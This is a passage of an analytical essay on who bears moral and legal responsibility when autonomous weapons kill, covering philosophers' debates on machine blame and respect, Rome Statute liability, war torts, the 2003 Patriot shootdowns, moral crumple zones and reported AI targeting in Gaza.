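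Baum and colleagues point out that insisting on control over each act would create a gap "by construction", since the whole purpose of delegating is to give up that control. This seems to correctly identify Matthias and Sparrow's mistake. Baum and colleagues also ask more of the officer than Himmelreich does. The officer has to say what the aircraft's instructions were about surrender, what he learned from its earlier missions and what he changed as a result. Sparrow might object that the victims are owed punishment as well as explanations, and that answerability without fault can't provide it. But when Sparrow explains why someone must be responsible, he asks largely that the relatives learn who it is and what the reasons were. An officer who has to answer can tell them most of that.

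However, the whole scheme depends on inspection. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with any records it kept, and the ones Kokhanovskyy described in Ukraine sent back no video. Baum and colleagues say that if people can't oversee a system properly, they have a duty to put off using it. Even if drones like those are only tools, this duty leads to Sparrow's advice not to launch them.

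## Whether a machine can be blamed or act for moral reasons

The argument that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings assumes that the machine itself can't be responsible. Most people find this obvious, but they disagree about why it's true, and a few philosophers deny it. Many people also feel it would be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it never made a mistake. They seem to worry that the machine has no moral reasons for what it does, or shows no respect for the person it kills.

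### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow holds that anyone we can fairly blame we can also fairly punish, so a machine is responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. We needn't be able to punish it in practice. A murderer who has fled abroad is still guilty, because it would be appropriate to punish him if we caught him. Sparrow also requires that the punishment cause suffering that moves us as human suffering does.

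The last condition is the hardest to meet. Sparrow imagines docking a machine's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it, and doubts that any of this would make it suffer. Telling a victim's relative that the machine's gears were short of oil, or that it couldn't go online to play chess, wouldn't convince her that it had suffered enough. For punishment to be possible, he argues, we would have to be able to pity the machine. If we later learned that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it compensation.

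This leads him to a paradox, because armies want autonomous weapons largely to avoid losing people, and a machine that passed the test would morally be a person. "Our machines would have become our soldiers," he writes, and we should be as concerned about their deaths as about those of human soldiers. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that the philosopher Bradley Strawser defends remotely piloted drones on the principle that commanders shouldn't expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk. If a machine could suffer, that principle would presumably protect the machine too.

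The paradox is a reason not to want such machines, but it doesn't show that they are impossible to build. It also depends on the machine's mind being inside the aircraft. If the mind ran on a computer in a bunker, the enemy could shoot down the aircraft without killing anybody. The machine would then be like a human drone pilot, who can be punished for a war crime but doesn't die when his drone is shot down.

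### Blame without suffering

Sparrow's own example of child soldiers makes it doubtful that suffering is what matters for responsibility. Children suffer when adults punish them, and we pity them for it, but Sparrow says they aren't responsible because they don't understand the full moral meaning of what they do. So suffering isn't enough, and once we also require understanding, it's unclear what suffering adds. Imagine a soldier with a brain injury that leaves him unable to feel distress. He knows that prisoners want to live and that shooting them is wrong, but he shoots one to avoid a long walk. Most people would presumably blame him, even though prison wouldn't bother him.

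Sparrow admits in a note that whether punishment must involve suffering depends on its purpose. He thinks it must if the purpose is retribution or deterrence, but perhaps not if the purpose is education or rehabilitation.

In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that a future military robot could deserve blame even if it couldn't feel pain. He expects engineers to want robots that respond to criticism, because robots that work among people will make mistakes, and criticism is one of the main ways people learn that they have done wrong. A robot with what he calls "machine guilt" would register that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this would change how it evaluates similar actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues have already built a rudimentary system of this kind. It raises a number representing guilt when an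 attack does more damage than expected, and it loses the use of its weapons as the number rises.

Cogley then argues that people use blame to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. He concludes that a robot deserves blame if it can do wrong, admit it and change. We could also disable or destroy the robot in a way that expresses condemnation, which he calls "punishment*". This isn't strictly punishment, because it doesn't harm the robot, but it might still teach, deter and restore trust. If all that's missing is the satisfaction of hurting someone, Cogley thinks we are better off without that satisfaction. And since the robot feels no pain and has few aims of its own, we wouldn't have to mourn it, which would dissolve Sparrow's paradox.

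Cogley seems right that pain isn't essential to blame, but his conditions are too easy to meet. When someone tells an email program that a message wasn't spam, the program registers the error, gives it more weight if its designers have marked such errors as serious, and treats similar messages differently afterwards. Nobody thinks the program deserves blame. Cogley could reply that misfiling an email isn't a moral wrong. But then the robot has to grasp what makes killing a prisoner different from misfiling an email, and machine guilt doesn't guarantee that it does. Cogley also allows that engineers could make the robot correct itself, without punishment, as soon as someone told it it had done wrong, which sounds a lot like repairing it.

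He expects the robot's moral abilities to cover only war, much as the Go-playing program AlphaGo is no use at chess. The robot would learn to tell combatants from noncombatants, but not students from professors. This might be enough to obey the laws of war, but it's doubtful that a robot with such narrow abilities could be blamed. Someone who shoots a prisoner knows that the prisoner is frightened and that his children will miss him, and neither fact has much to do with war in particular. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, similarly argues that murder is a great evil because of its place in a wide network of moral and emotional responses, which no set of rules captures.

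Cogley is more convincing when he argues that safety standards like Simpson and Müller's couldn't replace blame if machines became moral agents. Suppose an army trains a battalion so well that it endangers civilians less than any other, and one of its soldiers commits a war crime anyway. The battalion's record doesn't excuse her, because she chose to commit the crime. It wouldn't excuse a robot that could choose in the same sense either. But Cogley agrees that safety standards are enough for present weapons and those likely to follow soon.

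### What people blame and what deserves it

In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, the Swedish computer scientist Thomas Hellström treats responsibility as something people assign to others in degrees, as they do with children, and sets aside whether machines are really responsible. He expects people to assign more of it to machines with more "autonomous power", by which he means the range and sophistication of what a machine can do, sense and decide by itself. A landmine is fully autonomous, since nobody controls when it explodes, but it has very little autonomous power, because it can do only one thing in response to one trigger. A cruise missile that finds its way by comparing the ground with stored images has more. Phalanx and the SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun made for the border with the North that can be set to fire by itself, have more still.

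Studies suggest that people blame machines. Hellström cites one in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In another, people blamed a delivery robot more when it made its own decisions than when it asked for confirmation. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie refereed a game. Participants had to find seven objects, and the experimenters made sure everyone found more than that, but Robovie always insisted they had found only five. Afterwards 65% held it accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable.

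The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, but 71% of the participants believed that it was acting by itself. Many therefore blamed the robot for cheating them and overlooked the people responsible. A general whose drones had killed civilians might benefit from the same mistake. Hellström recognizes this danger and hopes that such research will help designers control people's unwanted tendency to blame robots. The fact that people blame something is poor evidence that it deserves blame. Medieval Europeans executed pigs for murder and, according to Cogley, once condemned a rooster to death for laying an egg.

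### Levels of moral agency

A machine can become more autonomous without becoming more responsive to moral considerations. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish levels of moral agency by both a machine's autonomy and its sensitivity to moral considerations.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational morality | Carries out moral choices that its designers and users have already made | Phalanx |
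| Functional morality | Assesses some morally relevant features of a situation and adjusts what it does | No weapon known to be in service; Arkin's prototype comes closest |
| Full moral agency | Understands moral reasons and can answer for its choices, as a normal adult can | None |

Phalanx fires on objects whose size, distance, speed and manoeuvres fall within set ranges. If those ranges exclude airliners, it's because an engineer considered airliners when setting them. A weapon with functional morality could itself recognise, for example, that a man is surrendering, and treat this as a reason not to fire. It still might not be responsible for what it does. A guard dog that has learned not to bite children responds to something that matters morally, but if it bites one, we blame its owner.

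A future drone might cross a continent, choose among fifty kinds of target and coordinate with a hundred other drones, and still be at the same moral level as Phalanx. Hellström may be right that people would blame it more than they blame Phalanx, but they would have no good reason to.

### Rules and judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, ask whether a machine can act morally at all. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering couldn't remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains that they found most existing objections too dependent on particular shortcomings. Their argument has two parts, and the first goes roughly like this:

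1. Acting rightly in war requires moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
3. A computer can only follow rules.
4. So a computer can't be relied on to act rightly in war.

A programmer might forbid a weapon to fire at anyone with raised hands. That rule could protect a man raising his hand to throw a grenade, and it wouldn't protect a wounded man who can't raise his broken arms. The programmer can add exceptions, but those will need exceptions too, and someone has to judge when each applies. Purves and colleagues point out that philosophers of very different schools accept this. Even John Stuart Mill, who based all of morality on promoting happiness, thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions.

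The premise about computers is weak. Cogley replies that it rests on an outdated picture of AI, because a neural network learns from examples and doesn't apply written rules. He suggests that people could score recorded and simulated battlefield decisions as morally better or worse, and that a network could learn from the scores. Two of the three philosophers, Jenkins and Purves, soon came close to conceding the point. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), they wrote that progress in machine learning had "rendered moot" worries about machine understanding, since AlphaGo and the quiz-playing computer Watson had outperformed people whether or not either system understood what it was doing.

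Go may be a poor guide to war, though, because every game ends with a clear result that a program can learn from, and no such result after a strike shows whether the killing was wrong. A weapon can learn this only from human verdicts on similar cases, and these will be scarcest for unusual cases, where judgement matters most. This is a serious practical difficulty, but Purves and colleagues wanted their objection not to depend on practical difficulties.

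### Acting for the right reasons

In the second part of their argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as people do, but they say it still couldn't make them for the right reasons. On the usual theories, to act for a reason you must have beliefs and desires, or at least see some fact as counting in favour of the act. They think machines have no such states. A machine might hold its fire when a child walks past, but not because it cares about the child. They conclude there's a moral reason against letting such a machine make life-and-death decisions, and compare using it to sending a sociopath to war.

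A sniper might enlist because he hates the enemy's people and enjoys killing them, yet fully obey the laws of war because he doesn't want to go to prison. A decent sniper in his place would fire the same shots. Most people would still feel that something was very wrong with the malicious sniper and would rather the army didn't employ him. Since both snipers would kill the same people, their reasons seem to matter as well as the results.

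Part of this unease is probably a suspicion that the sniper would break the rules if nobody were watching. If we knew he wouldn't, we could still object to his hatred, but a machine doesn't hate anyone. The sniper acts for bad reasons, while the machine, if Purves and colleagues are right, acts for no reasons at all, so it is more like a bored gunner who follows orders while thinking about something else. He gives no thought to the people his shells kill, yet hardly anyone considers it wrong to employ him. One might object that the gunner would stop if he saw a school bus near the target. That would be a strong reason to prefer him to a machine that shelled the bus, but Purves and colleagues have already granted that the machine would stop too.

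A sociopath is a better comparison for an autonomous weapon than the gunner is, because no moral reason could move a sociopath. But it's hard to imagine trusting a sociopath completely, so we can't easily tell how much of our unease would remain if we did.

The machine's reasons may also not be the ones that matter. According to the Blog of the APA, the autonomous weapons of the near future will inherit their goals from us, and they can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. If so, asking whether a drone acted for the right reasons makes no more sense than asking whether a bullet did. The reasons that matter would be those of the officer who launched the drone, and they may be good ones.

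Purves and colleagues would answer that a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell a soldier from a schoolgirl and exploded only under the soldier, but not to an ordinary landmine. Only the smarter mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They still think it would be better in one important respect, because it could spare civilians, and they say that other considerations can outweigh their objection. That's sensible, but it suggests that the objection doesn't carry much weight. If machines would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, it's hard to believe that five more people should die so that the killing is done for better reasons.

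### Respect for the person killed

Other critics argue that autonomous weapons wrong the people they kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that respect for human dignity requires a killer to recognise the victim as a human being, and that a machine can't do this. Christof Heyns, who served as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected that a machine reduces people to targets and that they can't appeal to its humanity.

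Sparrow develops this complaint in his 2016 article, starting from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons. Our actions should express an attitude to them, not just to the situation, and they should be able to recognise that attitude. When a machine picks the target, this relationship seems to be missing, because in some sense nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

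Sparrow himself concedes that if the machine isn't a moral agent, it may be only the means by which an officer kills, and then the relationship that matters is between her and the people she kills. She doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and when a soldier lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If those soldiers can respect the people they kill, so can she. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have found it hard to explain why it should matter so much whether a machine or a human does the killing.

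Sparrow therefore turns to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it's a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as contempt depends partly on what people generally consider contemptuous. Sparrow cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill, and infers that sending them to kill expresses profound disrespect. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, but admits that it makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

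Some defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether a person or a machine fires it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* discusses Scharre's version of this reply and answers that the objection is about what people owe one another, not about whether death by robot is more horrible.

Jenkins and Purves have a better reply, which is that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones doesn't exist. This works well against the claim that a relationship is missing, though Sparrow had already granted much of their point. It works less well against the argument from convention, because conventions needn't be consistent. An army lorry and a rubbish truck could carry a dead soldier home equally well, but his family would rightly be outraged by the rubbish truck. Similarly, artillery and autonomous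 weapons might be equally impersonal, yet only one of them insulting.

But conventions change. In 1139 a Church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, yet hardly anyone today would think a crossbow more insulting than a rifle. It's also hard to know what the convention is now. Sharkey (2018) counts more than 72 organisations from 31 countries in the campaign against autonomous weapons, but campaigners aren't a representative sample of the public, and many people who answer surveys may be picturing the robots in films.

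Jenkins and Purves add that if an army may permissibly send soldiers, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is compatible with respect. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, answers that using a weapon that is evil in itself is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives. He may be right, but that doesn't settle whether to use such a weapon, since he says that only the most hardline philosophers would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake.

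One could also ask the people at risk. Sparrow considers a claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were much more destructive. He calls such consent coerced, because the civilians could not reject both. That's a good reason to deny that their preference justifies the attacks. But if an attack will happen anyway, and we want to know which method shows them more respect, it would be strange to ignore what they say.

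### Disrespect without a responsibility gap

Sparrow links two complaints about autonomous weapons: that using them disrespects the people they kill, and that there is nobody to blame. In 2007 he based the second complaint on respect for the dead. In 2016 he added that where a responsibility gap exists, we can't plausibly say that the commander acknowledges the humanity of the people her machines kill. But either complaint can arise without the other.

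Suppose an autonomous weapon kills an enemy soldier who is loading a mortar, and the officer who launched it takes full responsibility and explains why she launched it. The soldier was a lawful target and nobody did anything wrong, so there's no responsibility gap. Asaro and Heyns would still object that no human considered this man and decided he should die. Now suppose a human pilot with an undetected brain tumour has a sudden delusion and bombs a column of prisoners. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but no machine chose the victims and nobody treated them as vermin.

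The objections about blame and moral reasons also call for different remedies. Holding an officer responsible for everything her weapon does addresses the objection about blame, but it doesn't ensure that anyone considered the people the weapon killed. Requiring a person to approve every target might satisfy Asaro and Heyns, but it's doubtful that someone who approves a grey shape on a thermal image every two seconds is recognising anyone's humanity.

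Neither complaint fits the deaths in Zaporizhzhia very well, since the drone crashed before it reached its target and didn't choose its victims. Their families could complain of disrespect, but their complaint would be against the people who sent the drone.

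## How blame falls on operators, commanders, makers and states

Even if the families in Zaporizhzhia know whom they blame, a court would need more than that to convict anyone. The legal requirements depend on whether the accused is an operator, a commander, a manufacturer or a state, and all four could escape legal responsibility. Outside the courts, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine, though that person may have had very little control over it.

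### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the general rule that a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. He intends a consequence if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo therefore intends the passengers' deaths, because he knows they will die, even though he doesn't want them to. An officer who is aware only of a risk that his weapon will hit civilians does not meet this test.

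Lawyers disagree about whether taking a risk can ever be enough for a war crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) says that nobody is criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does unless someone acted wilfully, and she counts recklessness as wilful. But in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges held that Article 30 excludes recklessness. If an officer sent a weapon with a terrible test record into a crowded town, a court could convict him on Crootof's reading, but on the judges' reading it probably couldn't unless he was practically certain that civilians would die.

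Even with the broader standard, Crootof thinks autonomous weapons will inevitably cause serious violations without anyone having been reckless. If a weapon sank a cruise ship or shot down a passenger jet although everyone involved had taken reasonable care, she holds that nobody should go to prison. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that guilt is especially hard to prove when the cause was machine learning, a misread sensor or a malfunction. A faulty sensor is less of a problem if a routine test would have exposed it, because a court can at least ask who skipped the test.

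### The commander and the machine

Command responsibility looks more promising, because it requires a less culpable state of mind. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for the crimes of forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and an officer who launched a weapon without opening the test report would seem to meet it.

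But the article covers crimes that subordinates commit, and a crime requires a guilty mind. If a machine has no mind, it commits no crime when it bombs prisoners, so there is no crime for the commander to have failed to prevent. The duty to punish doesn't fit either, because he can take a drone out of service but can't court-martial it. It is also hard to say how much control he has. In one respect he has more control over a drone than over a sergeant, because engineers can rewrite its software. But he can order a sergeant to stop, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas to receive such an order.

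In 2016 the legal scholar Neha Jain examined which existing doctrines might close the responsibility gap between the commander and the machine. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) explains her proposals, one of which is innocent agency. In Danaher's example, Grace mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some sugar in his father's tea. The boy is innocent, and the law treats Grace as the poisoner. Civil-law countries have a similar doctrine of perpetration through another person, and the ICC has applied it to people who commit crimes through an organisation they control. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill prisoners is guilty of killing them, just as Grace is guilty of the poisoning.

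Innocent agency is limited to what the officer intended or knew would happen. If Grace's son had found the poison himself and put it in the tea as an experiment, she would not be guilty of murder. Innocent agency solves the easy case, since hardly anyone doubted that a man who deliberately murders people with a robot is a murderer.

Jain therefore also considers command responsibility, and lower mental standards generally. Danaher objects that a commander may have had no way of knowing what a machine would do if its behaviour depended on learning and unpredictable sensor data. If the standard is recklessness, a court has to decide whether the commander must have thought the risk substantial, or whether it's enough that he noticed a risk other people consider substantial, since soldiers may see a risk as normal when it would horrify a jury. The court also has to decide whether he must have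 foreseen harm to a particular group of people or only civilian casualties in general. If the standard is negligence, the court has to ask what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, perhaps when the weapon did something no weapon had done before.

Danaher worries that an easy standard would discourage armies from using weapons that might do good. That seems exaggerated, since surgeons can be liable for negligence and still operate. However, surgeons have settled practices that define reasonable care, and commanders of autonomous weapons don't yet. Calling a careless officer a war criminal is also a problem, because it puts him in the same category as people who shoot prisoners for fun. If courts used the term for carelessness, it would soon mean less.

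Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the individuals involved. Besides serving deterrence and retribution, it says, punishing the guilty person helps victims avoid blaming his whole people, a reason for punishment that philosophers often overlook. If that's right, when an autonomous weapon destroys a village and there is no particular person to blame, the survivors may come to hate a whole country.

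### The manufacturer

Outside war, someone injured by a defective product can often win damages from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. In the United States, weapon makers have strong protection against such claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who survived a crash into the sea and then drowned. His escape hatch opened outwards, and the water held it shut. The Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers only the contractor knew about.

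American law also bars claims that arise from the military's combat activities in wartime. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the disaster as an example of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents. Relatives of the dead sued the government and companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims.

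There is a reasonable case for protecting contractors. The government decides how much to spend on a safer hatch, and it would be odd to make the company pay for building what the government ordered. The argument is less convincing for software that learns. The government can specify how often a target recogniser should be right, but not which mistakes it will make, because these depend largely on the training data the company chose. A court could reasonably find that nobody approved the design that killed the victim. It is uncertain whether American courts would do so, and the rule about combat would still be an obstacle.

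### The state

Autonomy makes the least difference to the responsibility of states. Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and a victim's government usually doesn't have to prove that any individual meant harm. A state that decides to use an autonomous weapon can hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that the weapon acted by itself.

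States owe reparations only for unlawful acts. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) describes this as an accountability gap built into the law of armed conflict, because nobody is liable for lawful acts that harm civilians unintentionally, "regardless of how many or how horrifically civilians are hurt." In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the *Vincennes* victims without admitting legal liability.

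Crootof's remedy is the war tort. She argues that criminal law determines who is guilty, while tort law deals with harm that nobody intended. In her view, the Industrial Revolution forced domestic courts to develop tort law, and autonomous weapons might force states to develop an international version. Under her 2022 proposal, a state would pay for civilian harm whether or not the attack was lawful. If an autonomous weapon hit a family's farmhouse, the family would have to show which state's weapon it was and what they had lost, but not what any officer had been thinking.

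This would do more for such families than any of the criminal doctrines. Its main weakness is that states would have to agree to it, and those with the most weapons would expect the largest bills. A Victorian factory owner had to obey courts that could seize his factory, but no court has that power over a major military state. Even if states paid, a rich one might treat the payments as a cost of fighting, and the relatives still wouldn't learn from a cheque who had decided to use the weapon, or why.

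### Two aircraft over Iraq

In the clearest real case of several people and machines contributing to a mistake, Patriot systems shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American system that uses radar-guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

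The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains what happened. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The operators saw a symbol showing that such a missile was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

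It's hard to blame the operators. They controlled the launch, but their ignorance seems to have been innocent. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace around them. If the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed them. The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited, but they had no way of knowing that.

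The British board of inquiry listed many contributory factors but didn't name culprits. For most of the factors, though, it's fairly clear whose job it was to prevent them.

| What contributed | Who was best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have | Whoever set and approved the criteria |
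| The rules of engagement gave too little protection to a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Senior commanders |
| Training neglected false alarms and the particular threat from Iraq | The US Army's trainers |
| The battery went into action without its full communications equipment | Planners and logistics staff |
| The battery lacked the codes for one type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | The battery and its headquarters |
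| The Tornado's own IFF had failed, probably from a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning | The Tornado's designers and engineers |
| The route home took no account of where the Patriots were | Airspace planners |

The advice to trust the system was worse than it sounds, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false. In fact, two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The people who designed the training had years to do this calculation, which a crew couldn't do in one minute. The Board also reported that IFF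 had performed badly in many exercises, and wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had fixed it properly.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of how it happened differ. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference had produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. He says the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile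 and hit White's aircraft instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official version, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. In this version the director mistakenly decided to fire, whereas in Hawley's he never made that decision. Hawley was writing from memory and clearly sympathised with the crews, but his version, unlike the official summary, explains how trained operators could have confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. In either version, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two machines of the same design can make the same mistake.

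### Who answered for it

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by those who shot down the Tornado, and that no one faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says, an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Central Command later told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he didn't hold "these young men responsible."

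The Rome Statute did not apply, because shooting down your own side's aircraft by mistake is a matter for military discipline and not a war crime. People were still to blame for the three deaths, so the case is not an example of a responsibility gap, even though no one was held to account. In 1992 Hawley had written a paper warning the army about running the Patriot in automatic mode. The army went on to reduce both the training and the experience of its crews. One of the lead technical specialists on the later investigation told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (the 2003 invasion). People who ignore a correct warning for eleven years have little claim to innocent ignorance. But there were many of them, most had made only a small part of the decision, some had presumably moved to other jobs, and nobody was trying to find out how much each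 of them was to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complicated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even though she had only limited control. This protects the technology's reputation, and Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and within two weeks a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But they had shut off the pumps because they thought there was too much cooling water, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much there was. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

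Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, shows how rules can produce the same result. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. Yet people are bad at taking over suddenly, and they get worse at flying by hand when a machine usually flies for them.

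In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian and that Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down, but Uber had given her the monotonous job of watching the car drive itself for hours.

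Military examples are easy to find. When the USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the navy initially blamed the crew. According to *Machine Failing*, later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The reprimand that the army board wanted for the Patriot's tactical director also fits Elish's description, but the Patriot case as a whole fits it less well. Central Command cleared the operators, the British board and the Defense Science Board openly criticised the system, and in the end nobody bore the blame.

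Elish's counterexample to the pattern of blaming operators is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. She notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault, and suggests that operators are most likely to take the blame immediately after a publicised disaster. Her explanation may apply to the Patriot, since the findings took fourteen months in one case and twenty in the other. It may also have helped the Patriot operators that they were soldiers and that their own side was investigating.

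An operator who gets blamed is a moral crumple zone only if the blame is misplaced, and that has to be shown. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that, after a cascade of problems, the ship had identified the aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group. The Tornado case was similar in that respect. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Other people's failures don't excuse him entirely, because he had more time than the Patriot crew and information was reaching the ship that something had gone wrong.

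Longo (2026) says in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of people working with drone swarms, that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation has explicitly assigned accountability to particular roles. Assigning it in advance is sensible, but can itself put the blame on an operator who has little control. American aviation rules explicitly make the pilot responsible for the aircraft, and Elish complains that responsibility stayed with the pilot while control moved elsewhere. The person in the accountable role needs the time, information and authority to do the job. Hawley says the Pentagon's demand for "positive human control" over such weapons has often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

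### Approving what a machine proposes

Having a person approve each target may not settle who is responsible when a decision-support system makes a mistake. Sparrow asked whether the fighter pilot in his example is still responsible if the software's label is wrong. The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no wider picture of the air, so they could hardly check the label. Their case suggests that much of the responsibility moves to the people who put them in that position.

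The best-known recent case is Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Outsiders can't check either account properly, since the army hasn't published its records and the officers were anonymous.

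If the officers were telling the truth, the approvals were close to worthless. Twenty seconds for each of 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for one person, and an error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The Patriot crew had only a minute because they believed a missile was about to hit them, but a suspected militant asleep at home isn't about to attack anyone, so the 20 seconds would have resulted from a choice about how many targets to approve. The people who made that choice would be more to blame than an exhausted officer who kept up, although he could still have asked for more time.

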